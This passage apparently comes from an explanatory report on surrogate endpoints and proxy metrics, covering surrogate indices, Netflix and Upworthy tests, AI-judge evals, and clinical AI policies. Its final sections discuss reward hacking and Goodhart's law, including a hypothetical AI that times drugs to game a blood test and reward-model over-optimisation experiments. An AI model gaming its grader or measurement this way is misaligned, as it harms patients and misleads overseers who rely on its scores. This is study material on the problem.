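| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Anyone who assumed after six quarters that the effect would continue unchanged would have estimated almost twice the actual effect, because the benefit later faded. The index came close to the actual effect, and Athey and colleagues report that it reduced the standard error by 35%. It was more precise because it excludes variation in later employment that the early results don't predict.

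That precision can mislead. With three quarters of data, the index gave 4.2 points with a standard error of only 0.4, so its 95% interval, about 3.4 to 5.0, excluded the true estimate. A researcher with only the data available at the time could not have known to wait three more quarters. The researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

They could also use those results to test the assumptions. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, the programme made a further difference of only 0.4 points (standard error 0.8), which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside later had employment rates 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a difference too large to be chance. The index may still have worked because a gap that affects both arms equally cancels out when one arm is subtracted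 from the other. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-term results for a given kind of programme. A reanalysis of the same trial, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), found that an index got closer to the true effect as it included more quarters and more kinds of measures. In a business setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with observed revenue from customers after 18 months. With more than one month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment effect.

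Clinical trials can't easily use the index as an endpoint. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that the index depends on patients' characteristics before treatment, which regulators generally don't accept in an endpoint because a company could use them to manipulate the result. The paper proposes formulas that researchers fix before the trial and that use only measurements taken after treatment.

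### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 Netflix tests of recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 new versions. For each version, they used the first 14 days of a daily metric to predict its 63-day average. If Netflix launched every version with a positive and statistically significant effect, the predicted and actual 63-day results would have led to the same decision about 95% of the time.

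This figure overstates how well the index identifies good versions, because most versions fail both on the index and at two months. The index would have launched only 65% of the versions that passed at two months, and 79% of the versions it would have launched passed. If 100 of 1,000 versions pass at two months, the index would launch 65 of them and 17 that fail. It would be wrong about 52 versions (the 35 it missed and the 17 that fail), or about 5%. A rule that launched nothing would be wrong about 100 versions, which is still 90% agreement.

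The 14-day and 63-day results also agree partly because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. The same people supply both results, so chance differences between the groups affect both.

More reassuringly, Netflix would not have launched any version that was significantly harmful at two months if it had relied on the index. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements this way, but that two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many tests. They conclude that the faster cycle is probably worth the errors. That is reasonable for a company that can withdraw a disappointing feature, but less so for a hospital, where a bad treatment policy can cause deaths.

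### How often the long-term effect reverses

Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought an effect seldom changes sign between the short and long run, and that published work overstates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers, for instance, could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

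The size of an effect changes more often. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The music service Pandora tested how many adverts listeners would tolerate and found that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Participants named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The clearest public examples concern quality:

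| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some content-quality rules for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube showed "trashy" or tabloid-style videos less | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

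The Facebook quality test and the YouTube test also appear in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Its participants generally believed that many quality measures help platforms keep their users. A two-week test would have led Facebook to drop useful rules and YouTube to reject a good change. The experience of Microsoft's search engine Bing suggests how a short test can mislead. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, people searched more to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

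The experts' view that reversals are rare deserves some weight, since they have seen many unpublished tests, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop a test early if the effect is very large, and keep tests running mainly for their most important changes. They are especially likely to stop testing clearly harmful versions, so there is less evidence on how well proxies predict harm. Two months is also short compared with the Facebook cases, where the final result took one or two years to appear.

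### Learning from past effects

The surrogate index relies on the relationship between early and later behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues report that many participants doubted whether this relationship shows what a product change will do, because people with more free time use a platform more both now and later. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, several methods that relied on such patterns gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

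Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tested the assumptions behind a linear surrogate index using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If the assumptions held, the formula that predicts users' average behaviour on day 55 from the first 20 days would also predict the treatment effect on day 55 from the early effects. But the formula fitted to the treatment effects was significantly different (*P* = 0.00002). The researchers propose predicting long-term effects directly from early effects in past experiments, giving weight only to experiments whose early effects were similar to those of the new one. Medicine uses a similar method to validate surrogates across trials. Hartog and colleagues report better predictions than with simplified versions of the surrogate index, but they could not test the index itself because they had only group averages.

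Few companies have enough long experiments for this. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used its archive to compare launch rules on 123 past tests. Netflix adopted a new proxy metric as a result and, by the time of the paper, had computed it for 257 tests. For companies with fewer long tests, workshop participants thought the short-term version of the metric a company cares about was often hard to improve on as a proxy.

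### Why agreement with human judges is not enough

Companies that build products on language models often test a change before any user sees it. In an offline evaluation, or eval, they run the old and new versions on a set of tasks and ask another language model to judge the answers. They usually validate the eval by checking that the AI judge agrees with human judges. Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that this check doesn't show which changes a company can release to all users without an A/B test.

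Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the example of an AI agent that answers customers' questions. The judge rates whether each reply resolves the problem correctly under the company's policy. The company wants problems to stay resolved, without a transfer to a human or another message from the customer within seven days. Suppose a change makes the replies more accurate but so long that customers stop reading and ask for a human. The judge's ratings could match those of human reviewers on every reply, and the company would still be wrong to ship the change.

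To rely on the eval, the company needs to know whether past changes that improved the eval also improved the online result. This is trial-level surrogacy, with each product change treated as a clinical trial. Such evidence is only beginning to appear. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that five agents developed using evals all raised customer satisfaction in live use. This supports the development method, but it doesn't show how much the eval must improve for the next change to be safe.

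### Why a perfect proxy within each test can still fail

The four cancer drugs in the previous section showed that a proxy can predict outcomes for patients but not for trials. Some of those drugs caused harm through routes the proxy didn't capture. Schultzberg proves that even a proxy that captures the entire effect in every test can be useless for predicting whether the next change will help.

The proof uses changes that raise the proxy by either 1 or 2 points. Each change affects the outcome only through the proxy, but the value of a proxy point differs from change to change. The four possible cases are equally common:

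| Change | Effect on the proxy | Effect of each proxy point on the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each test, people with the same proxy value have the same expected outcome under both versions, so the capture condition holds exactly. But half of the changes that raise the proxy by 1 point are harmful, as are half of those that raise it by 2. In terms of the surrogate index, the surrogacy assumption holds but the comparability assumption fails.

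Trial-level surrogacy can also hold when the capture condition fails. Suppose every change has exactly the same effect on the proxy as on the outcome, but each person's proxy value also contains random noise. The average effect on the proxy then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, but a single noisy reading doesn't fully capture what the treatment did for that person. Neither kind of surrogacy implies the other, so a company or hospital that wants to predict the effect of its next change has to test trial-level surrogacy directly.

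### How noise hides a useful proxy

As in medical trials, noise in the estimated effects can make the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's invented figures for the support agent, the true *R*² between effects on the eval and effects on the resolution rate is 0.6. The true eval effects have a variance of 4 and measurement noise adds 1, so 4/5 or 80% of the observed variation is real. For the online effects, the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, so only 50% is real. The company would observe

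*R*² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might discard a useful eval.

The remedy is to subtract the known noise variances before calculating *R*². Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 past changes with a true *R*² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The estimates averaged 0.13 without the correction and 0.53 with it, though a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

This correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which is plausible when the eval uses a separate set of tasks. If the judge scores the same conversations that supply the online result, the errors are correlated, as they are in a clinical trial when both measures come from the same patients. In one simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true *R*² of 0.6 look like 0.98.

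### A rule for shipping, testing or rejecting a change

Schultzberg uses the corrected relationship to set a rule for when to run an A/B test. The company ships a change without a test if the probability that it fails to improve the online result is at most 10%. It rejects the change if the probability that it improves that result is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

In the support-agent example, the average past change improved the eval by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the predicted effect of a new change on the resolution rate is

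0.05 + 0.093 × (eval gain − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of 0.216. For the risk to be 10%, the prediction must lie 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.277. Solving for the eval gain gives 2.94 points. This is a surrogate threshold effect, like those that medical researchers calculate for blood pressure or bone density. The corresponding threshold for rejecting a change is a loss of 3.02 points.

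Only 14% of changes would score above the upper threshold and 6% below the lower one, so the company would still test the other 80%. About 5% of the shipped changes would fail to help, which is fewer than the rule allows, because most of them score well above the threshold. A more precise eval would let the company skip more tests. Halving the eval's standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the shipping threshold to 2.36 points, while doubling it to 2 points raises the threshold to 5.18.

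A real company must estimate these figures from its own past tests. In simulations with a 5% limit, the estimated rule exceeded the limit in 20% of cases when based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when based on 400. The past changes must also be comparable to the new one, because mixing different kinds of change can make a useless eval look predictive. Once the rule is in use, the company no longer sees online results for the changes it ships, so Schultzberg recommends still testing a random share of them online.

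### A judge that is slightly worse at recognising the new version

Running more tasks reduces random noise in an eval, but it doesn't correct a biased judge. Suppose the old version of the support agent gives a good answer on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If those rates are the same for both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

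Now suppose that the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The pass rates are

Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The judge's verdicts show a loss of 0.25 points. But the judge is correct on 92% of the old version's answers and 90% of the new version's, so a company that checked only the judge's overall agreement with humans would probably be satisfied with it. Testing more tasks would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

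One known cause of such a difference is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. The company can detect the difference by having people label a sample of answers from both versions and comparing the judge's accuracy on each. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by up to 3 points between versions, a reported loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2.

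Human experts can make the same mistake. If the hospital's cardiologists are slightly less likely to recognise a good treatment plan from the AI because it combines drugs in an unfamiliar way, their ratings could favour the doctors' policy even if the AI's plans are better.

### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. The analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate randomised test. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get from the article, without holding back the point to make them click. The online result was the share of readers who clicked.

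After correction for noise, *R*² was 0.023, so the ratings barely predicted which headline would get more clicks. Noise was not the main problem, because about 93% of the observed variation in the eval effects and 74% in the click effects was real. The rule set a shipping threshold of 134 points, which no headline could reach on a scale from 0 to 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test instead of shipping.

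This shows that the rule can screen out an uninformative proxy. The result is weak evidence about AI judges in general, because the judge rated something other than what the test measured. A headline may get more clicks because it withholds the point. Schultzberg chose the mismatch to distinguish precise measurement from useful prediction, and notes that a judge designed to predict engagement might do better. The analysis also combined ten kinds of headline change, with too few examples of each to tell whether the ratings were useful predictors for some of them.

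### Why Netflix's proxy worked better

Netflix's proxy was an early reading of the metric it wanted to improve. Viewers' habits in the first two weeks tend to persist, and those two weeks count towards the final result. Upworthy's proxy measured clarity, while the outcome was clicks, so the ratings could help only if clearer headlines reliably attracted more or fewer readers. This difference in what the proxies measured is probably the main reason only Netflix's was useful, although the two results are not on the same scale, since 95% agreement on decisions is compatible with a modest *R*².

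Early results on a metric can mispredict later results on the same metric. At YouTube, a change that later increased watch time looked harmful based on early watch time, while a separate judgement of video quality correctly favoured it. A different measurement can be a better proxy if it detects something that affects the outcome slowly, such as trust in the service.

For the hospital, the number of deaths within six months would be an early measure of five-year survival, whereas cholesterol and cardiologists' ratings measure something else. This count would include deaths from bleeding or any other side effect, even one that nobody had thought to look for. But a trial would need many more patients to detect a difference in deaths than in cholesterol, and a six-month count would miss harm that takes years to build up.

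## Does a proxy validated on human decisions hold for an AI's decisions?

Researchers validate a proxy on particular treatments, and anyone who uses it for another assumes that the new treatment resembles the old ones. Schultzberg states this assumption in terms of an intervention class, the set of comparable changes over which the proxy has been validated. The past changes and the next one must be independent draws from the same population, which Schultzberg considers the strongest assumption in the method.

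In clinical trials, statisticians call a similar assumption transportability, which often means that patients with a given proxy result have the same average outcome in the new study as in the old one. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, think this is probably unrealistic even between ordinary trials, because the patients or how they are treated may differ. *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022) notes that any test borrowing from a past study needs some strong assumption of this kind, and advises researchers not to use the past study if they have reason to doubt the assumption. The hospital has reason to doubt it when an AI prescribes combinations no cardiologist would choose.

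### How an unfamiliar policy can break the link

Suppose the hospital has many trials of policies that cardiologists designed. In these trials, each extra percentage point of patients at the cholesterol target is associated with 0.3 extra points of survival, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of one point. If the AI brings 20 points more patients to the target, as in the earlier example, the predicted benefit is six points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 8. But with the bleeding from that example, survival falls by two points. The interval excludes this result because its width reflects only how much the cardiologists' policies differed from one another.

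Those policies may have differed too little to test the proxy well. Doctors avoid combinations they know or suspect are dangerous, so trials of their policies include few treatments that both improve cholesterol and cause serious bleeding. Cholesterol may look like a good proxy partly because the doctors' caution excluded the cases in which it would have failed. The AI can be better than doctors at finding ways to lower cholesterol without being as cautious, and training it on the proxy would favour treatments that lower cholesterol even if they cause serious bleeding.

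The AI may also move the proxy further than anyone has before. If no earlier policy raised the share of patients at the target by more than ten points, the six-point prediction depends on the line staying straight beyond the observed range.

### What new classes of drug show

Drug developers face this problem whenever a drug works in a new way. Torcetrapib improved two cholesterol measures but increased deaths. New drugs may also help explain why progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) notes that the earlier, stronger result came from trials of modern chemotherapy alone, while a later analysis included targeted drugs. Some targeted drugs are unsuitable for patients whose tumours have resistance mutations.

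Papanikos and colleagues offer a more cautious version of the hierarchical model, which borrows data from other classes of drugs. In their version, the slope for a class can either follow the pattern of the other classes or be estimated independently, and the data determine how much weight each possibility gets. This limits the error when one class is very different. But it can't help much before the first outcome trial of an AI's policy, because without outcome data for that new class, the weight stays where the analysts set it.

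Hsiao and Parast estimate the probability that a treatment is harmful despite good proxy results in a new study. For each arm, they fit an average curve relating the outcome to the proxy across past studies, and measure how much individual studies differ from it. They then generate, say, 500 plausible pairs of curves for the new study, apply them to its proxy results, and count how often the resulting treatment effect is negative. If 40 of the 500 are negative, the estimated probability of harm is 8%.

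The hospital could calculate this for the AI within weeks of measuring cholesterol. But the method assumes that the new study strays from the average curve in the same way the old ones did. If the AI's treatments cause a kind of harm absent from the past studies, 8% will be too low.

### How pooling can create a relationship that isn't there

Validating the proxy on a broader collection of policies, some from doctors and some from AIs, can go wrong, as Schultzberg shows with a simple construction. Suppose a group of hospitals has tried two kinds of change equally often. Some changes cut costs, and on average they lower both the proxy and the outcome by three points. Others add care, and on average they raise both by three. Within each kind, the effects on the proxy and the outcome each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other, so *R*² is zero.

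When someone pools them, the difference between the averages adds 3² = 9 to each variance, and 3 × 3 = 9 to the covariance:

*R*² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The correlation is 0.9, which would pass the German institute IQWiG's test for a valid surrogate if there were enough trials. But the proxy shows only whether a change cut costs or added care, which the hospitals already knew. Among the changes that add care, one that raises the proxy by four points is no more likely to help than one that raises it by two.

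It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing AI models. A much more capable model will probably score higher on a test and also do better in practice, so test scores and practical performance will be correlated across models of very different ability. Schultzberg calls this the extreme case of pooling, because companies then use the test to judge small changes to one product.

In a simulation meant to resemble a company's records, the true *R*² was 0.72 for changes to a model's instructions and 0.02 for replacing the model with another. The pooled figure was 0.27. A shipping rule fitted to the pooled data, with a 5% limit on the risk of error, released 9.8% of the model replacements without a test, and 10.6% of those didn't help. A rule fitted only to model replacements sent all of them to an A/B test. These figures are invented, so they don't show that real replacements are harder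 to predict. But replacing cardiologists with an AI is more like replacing a model than adjusting its instructions.

### Which policies belong in one class?

Schultzberg insists that a company define its classes before it estimates how well the proxy works. Otherwise it could try different groupings until one gave a high *R*². The hospital might define a class as "policies that choose among these twelve drugs, at licensed doses, for adults who have had a heart attack". A narrower definition makes the policies more alike but leaves fewer past trials to learn from. It seems sensible to define the class by what its policies do to patients, since two AIs with different designs may prescribe almost identically.

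Two statistical tests can then check the definition. One compares the slope of the proxy-outcome line between subgroups of the class. The other uses the line to predict the outcomes of trials not used to fit it, and checks whether the predictions are right on average and neither too spread out nor too bunched. The slope test would miss the problem in the 0.81 example because the slope is zero in both groups. The prediction test would catch it, but only if run on each group separately. The pooled line predicts an extra 0.9 points of benefit for every point on the proxy, but within each group the real benefit doesn't change with the proxy.

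AI suppliers also replace their systems often, so the hospital has to decide whether each new version still belongs to the old class. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has faced this question with AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers only the current "locked" version. A major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, might require a new qualification. Drug companies that use the tool must document even minor changes when they apply for approval.

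The hospital can compare two versions of an AI that makes decisions by running both on the same patient records. If they choose different treatments for 2% of patients, survival under the two versions can differ by at most two percentage points in a similar population, even if every changed decision were fatal. That is tolerable when the expected benefit is six points. If they differ for 30% of patients, this limit is too loose to be useful, and the hospital should treat the new version as a new policy unless it already knows how the swapped treatments affect survival.

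### Choosing the right treatment for each patient

Trials usually compare treatments on average, but the AI picks a treatment for each patient. A proxy may correctly show that two drugs are both better than nothing and still rank them in the wrong order. If the proxy is cholesterol and the AI always picks the drug with the larger effect on it, every patient could get the less effective drug.

Ranking also matters when there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, give an example in which the proxy is right about whether each person benefits but wrong about who benefits most. Suppose an intensive follow-up programme has places for half of the hospital's patients, whose frailty *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The programme raises a patient's chance of reaching the cholesterol target by 6 + 4*x* percentage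 points, and their chance of survival by 6 − 4*x*. With places for everyone, cholesterol would lead to the right decision. With places for half, it sends them to the wrong people:

| Who gets the places | Average survival benefit among them (points) | Rise in overall survival (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The frailest half, whose cholesterol improves most | 3 | 1.5 |
| Half the patients, chosen by lottery | 4 | 2.0 |
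| The least frail half, who benefit most | 5 | 2.5 |

Xu and colleagues propose three measures for judging a proxy used in this way. Surrogate regret is the loss compared with the best possible rule, here 1.0 point. Surrogate gain is the benefit compared with treating nobody, here 1.5 points. Surrogate efficiency is the benefit compared with a lottery, here −0.5. A hospital that looked only at the gain would think the proxy was doing well, even though it did worse than a lottery.

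Estimating these measures requires outcome data, but the outcome and the proxy can come from different groups of similar people, as long as both datasets record the treatment and the relevant characteristics. Xu and colleagues tried this on 25.3 million records from randomised advertising experiments. The true outcome was a purchase, and the proxies were whether people saw the advert and whether they visited the website. When the budget allowed the advert to be shown to 5% to 20% of people, rules learned from either proxy always did better than choosing people at random. Dividing the reported gain by the sum of gain and regret suggests these rules achieved 68% to 93% of the benefit of a rule learned from purchases.

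That is encouraging, but these proxies were more closely tied to their outcomes than cholesterol is to survival. People generally have to visit a website before they can buy from it, whereas patients can survive or die for many reasons unrelated to cholesterol.

### When an AI takes the measurement

An AI can also supply the proxy. On 8 December 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI tool for drug development (FDA, 2025), for use in trials in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists score biopsies for these features but often disagree. AIM-NASH scores them on the same scale, and a pathologist accepts or rejects each score.

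The FDA qualified the tool based on studies in which pathologists using it agreed with an expert consensus about as closely as pathologists working alone did. The EMA found that the tool's scores were no worse than individual pathologists' for fat and scarring, and better for two features on which pathologists disagree most. These studies show that the AI can measure a known endpoint, but they don't show whether a drug that improves biopsy scores prevents liver failure. That question existed before the AI, and the tool doesn't make it harder to answer.

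An AI can also create a new endpoint by predicting the true outcome from data that doctors don't normally use for that purpose. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) train a model on untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then apply it to ECGs from before and after a treatment. If the two ECGs are two years apart and the outcome is heart failure five years after the second, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five from the second. The difference between the predictions is the estimated treatment effect, so each patient serves as their own control.

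This works if the model is perfect and six assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Meaning for the ECG model | Testable? |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | ECGs like those of the treated patients could also occur in the training data | Yes |
| Markov sufficiency | Once the model has a later ECG, an earlier one adds nothing | Yes |
| Baseline sufficiency | If nobody treats the patient, the first ECG predicts the outcome as well as one taken a little later | Yes |
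| Consistency | The treatment is well defined and doesn't mix versions with different effects | No |
| Comparability | Without treatment, patients with the same ECG have the same risk in both datasets | No |
| Surrogacy | Treated patients have the same risk as untreated patients with the same ECG | No |

Surrogacy is the hardest condition to satisfy, and a model can predict very well without satisfying it. Dean and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated patients whose health depends on two hidden variables, only one of which the treatment changes. In the first version, the AI sees the treated variable clearly and the other poorly. In the second, it is the reverse. The AI predicts outcomes equally well in both, with an *R*² of about 0.51, so a developer who reported only predictive accuracy could not tell the two models apart. But its estimate of the treatment effect is almost exactly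 right in the first version, while in the second it misses about 0.53 of a true effect of roughly 0.66.

If researchers know the true outcomes of some treated patients, they can correct the estimate:

corrected effect = predicted effect + average error in treated patients − average error in untreated patients

Each error is the actual outcome minus the prediction. Suppose the AI predicts that a drug raises the risk of heart failure by three percentage points. Among patients with known outcomes, the risk was four points higher than predicted for those who were treated and one point higher for those who were not. The corrected effect is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 points. In the simulation with the poor proxy, knowing the outcomes of 5% of the treated patients removed nearly all the bias. The confidence interval was about 30% narrower than the interval from those outcomes alone, roughly the same improvement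 as collecting twice as many outcomes.

Dean and colleagues also tested the method on breast cancer patients who had received one of two treatments known to increase the risk of heart failure. Anthracyclines cause largely irreversible structural damage to the heart, while trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway and its effect may be reversible. The model had learned from 491,090 ECGs, none of them from patients on either treatment, and the testable assumptions seemed to hold. Without correction, its estimates were closer to the observed long-term effects for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. Once corrected using the outcomes of half the patients, they were consistent with the observed effects for both. The initial difference would fit the explanation that the ECG registers one kind of damage better than the other, but it may not be due to the mechanism, because the trastuzumab group had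 only 195 patients and the comparison wasn't randomised.

The correction requires patients who were treated long enough ago to have an outcome. With it, the hospital could collect fewer five-year results on the AI's policy, but it would still have to wait five years for them. When some outcomes are available, researchers also don't have to commit to a proxy. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, start with an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy. They switch to one that assumes surrogacy only if its estimated error is smaller.

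### When earlier validation carries over

A proxy can still hold when the mechanism is new. Hsiao and Parast mention imatinib, a leukaemia drug that regulators first approved because it improved blood counts and reduced the number of cells with the disease's genetic abnormality. Later studies confirmed that patients lived longer. These tests measure the leukaemia itself, so a drug could hardly improve the results greatly without affecting the main threat to the patients' lives.

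A proxy is safest when the decision can affect the outcome only through it. Suppose an AI chooses which patients to phone about a flu vaccination and what to tell them. A phone call is unlikely to prevent flu except by persuading someone to get vaccinated, so vaccination remains a good proxy even if the AI's choices look strange. The hospital would still have to consider who got vaccinated, because the vaccine protects some people more than others. Cholesterol would rarely qualify as such a proxy for decisions about drugs, because few drugs act by a single route.

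Earlier validation also carries over better if the AI chooses among familiar treatments. If every combination it prescribes has already been tested in trials that measured both cholesterol and survival, the side effects are probably known. The remaining danger is that the AI gives a familiar treatment to kinds of patients who haven't received it before, such as a high dose to frail people when doctors had always avoided this.

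The hospital can check for this before the AI treats anyone by running it on past records and counting how many of its plans match a treatment that similar patients received in those trials. The hospital could then rely on the proxy for the plans that match, and use the others only in a trial that measures survival.

To test whether cholesterol still predicts survival when the AI makes the decisions, the hospital should write down the predicted effect on survival before it sees the result. A trial with 1,000 patients per arm would measure the effect to within about four percentage points. It would very probably detect the harm from bleeding, which leaves survival eight points below the prediction, but it would often miss a harm of three points. The hospital would therefore need a larger trial, or several trials of policies in the same class, before it could rely on cholesterol to judge the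 next version.

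## What happens when an AI is trained on the proxy?

Encainide suppressed extra heartbeats because of its fixed chemistry, whereas training repeatedly changes an AI's behaviour to score better on the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the AI tries out actions, a grader (often a program) gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. If lower cholesterol after six weeks earns a higher reward, training favours whatever lowers the patient's cholesterol, even if it harms the patient, so the surrogate paradox becomes more likely.

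Goodhart's law, which bears the name of the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used them to interpret experiments on language models. At the hospital they might look like this:

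| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains random error, so the top score is partly luck | The plan with the best cholesterol results owes some of its lead to chance |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the outcome in the usual range but not beyond it | The AI pushes cholesterol lower than any earlier trial did, and the extra reduction doesn't help |
| Causal | Something else affects both the proxy and the outcome | Robust patients have lower cholesterol and live longer, but lowering a frail patient's cholesterol does nothing |
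| Adversarial | The AI manipulates the measurement | The AI times each drug so that its effect peaks on the day of the blood test |

### The best of 100 options

The regressional form is the simplest to calculate. Suppose the AI chooses among 100 treatment plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is the true value plus an independent error, also normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's variance is then 1 + 1 = 2, and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores

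2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Its expected true value is the score multiplied by the share of the proxy's variance that is real:

3.5 × 1 / (1 + 1) ≈ 1.8

Half of the winner's score is luck. Choosing by the proxy still gets the hospital about 70% of the value it could get if it knew every plan's true value, while choosing at random would get it 0. Searching through 10,000 plans would raise the winner's score to 5.4 and its true value to 2.7. With this kind of error, more searching always helps, and the hospital would go wrong only if it took the winner's score for its true value.

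The result depends on large errors being extremely rare. A normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws, so a plan with a very high score almost certainly has a good true value too. Other errors are heavy-tailed, so very large ones are uncommon but do occur. For instance, severe liver damage can lower cholesterol because the liver makes much of it, so a plan that poisons the liver might score far better than any plan that works as intended.

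Suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example in which about 3% of errors are above 10. Among 100 plans, about three will have an error that large, while the best true value is only about 2.5, so the plan with the largest error nearly always gets the highest proxy score. That plan is barely better than one picked at random, with an expected true value of about 0.06, compared with 1.8 before. With 10,000 plans, the expected true value falls to about 0.0006, so searching more plans now makes the result worse.

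### Over-optimising a learned reward

We can observe this in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as the language model gets better at raising the predicted one. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored them.

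They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-*n*, it followed the formula

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The quantity *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers differ from what the language model would ordinarily write. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, the gold score would peak at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The score there would be 1.0, and picking the best of 60,000 would lower it to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and then confirmed it with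 an experiment that went up to 60,000.

If the only problem had been normally distributed error, as in the example with 100 plans, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues think the extremal form was mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers were better among those a reward model was trained on, it might give high scores to answers that are far too long. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. However, the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers warn that their formulas may fail for stronger models.

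Later experiments showed similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning version of the formula fitted their results well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

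√min(log *M*, *K*)

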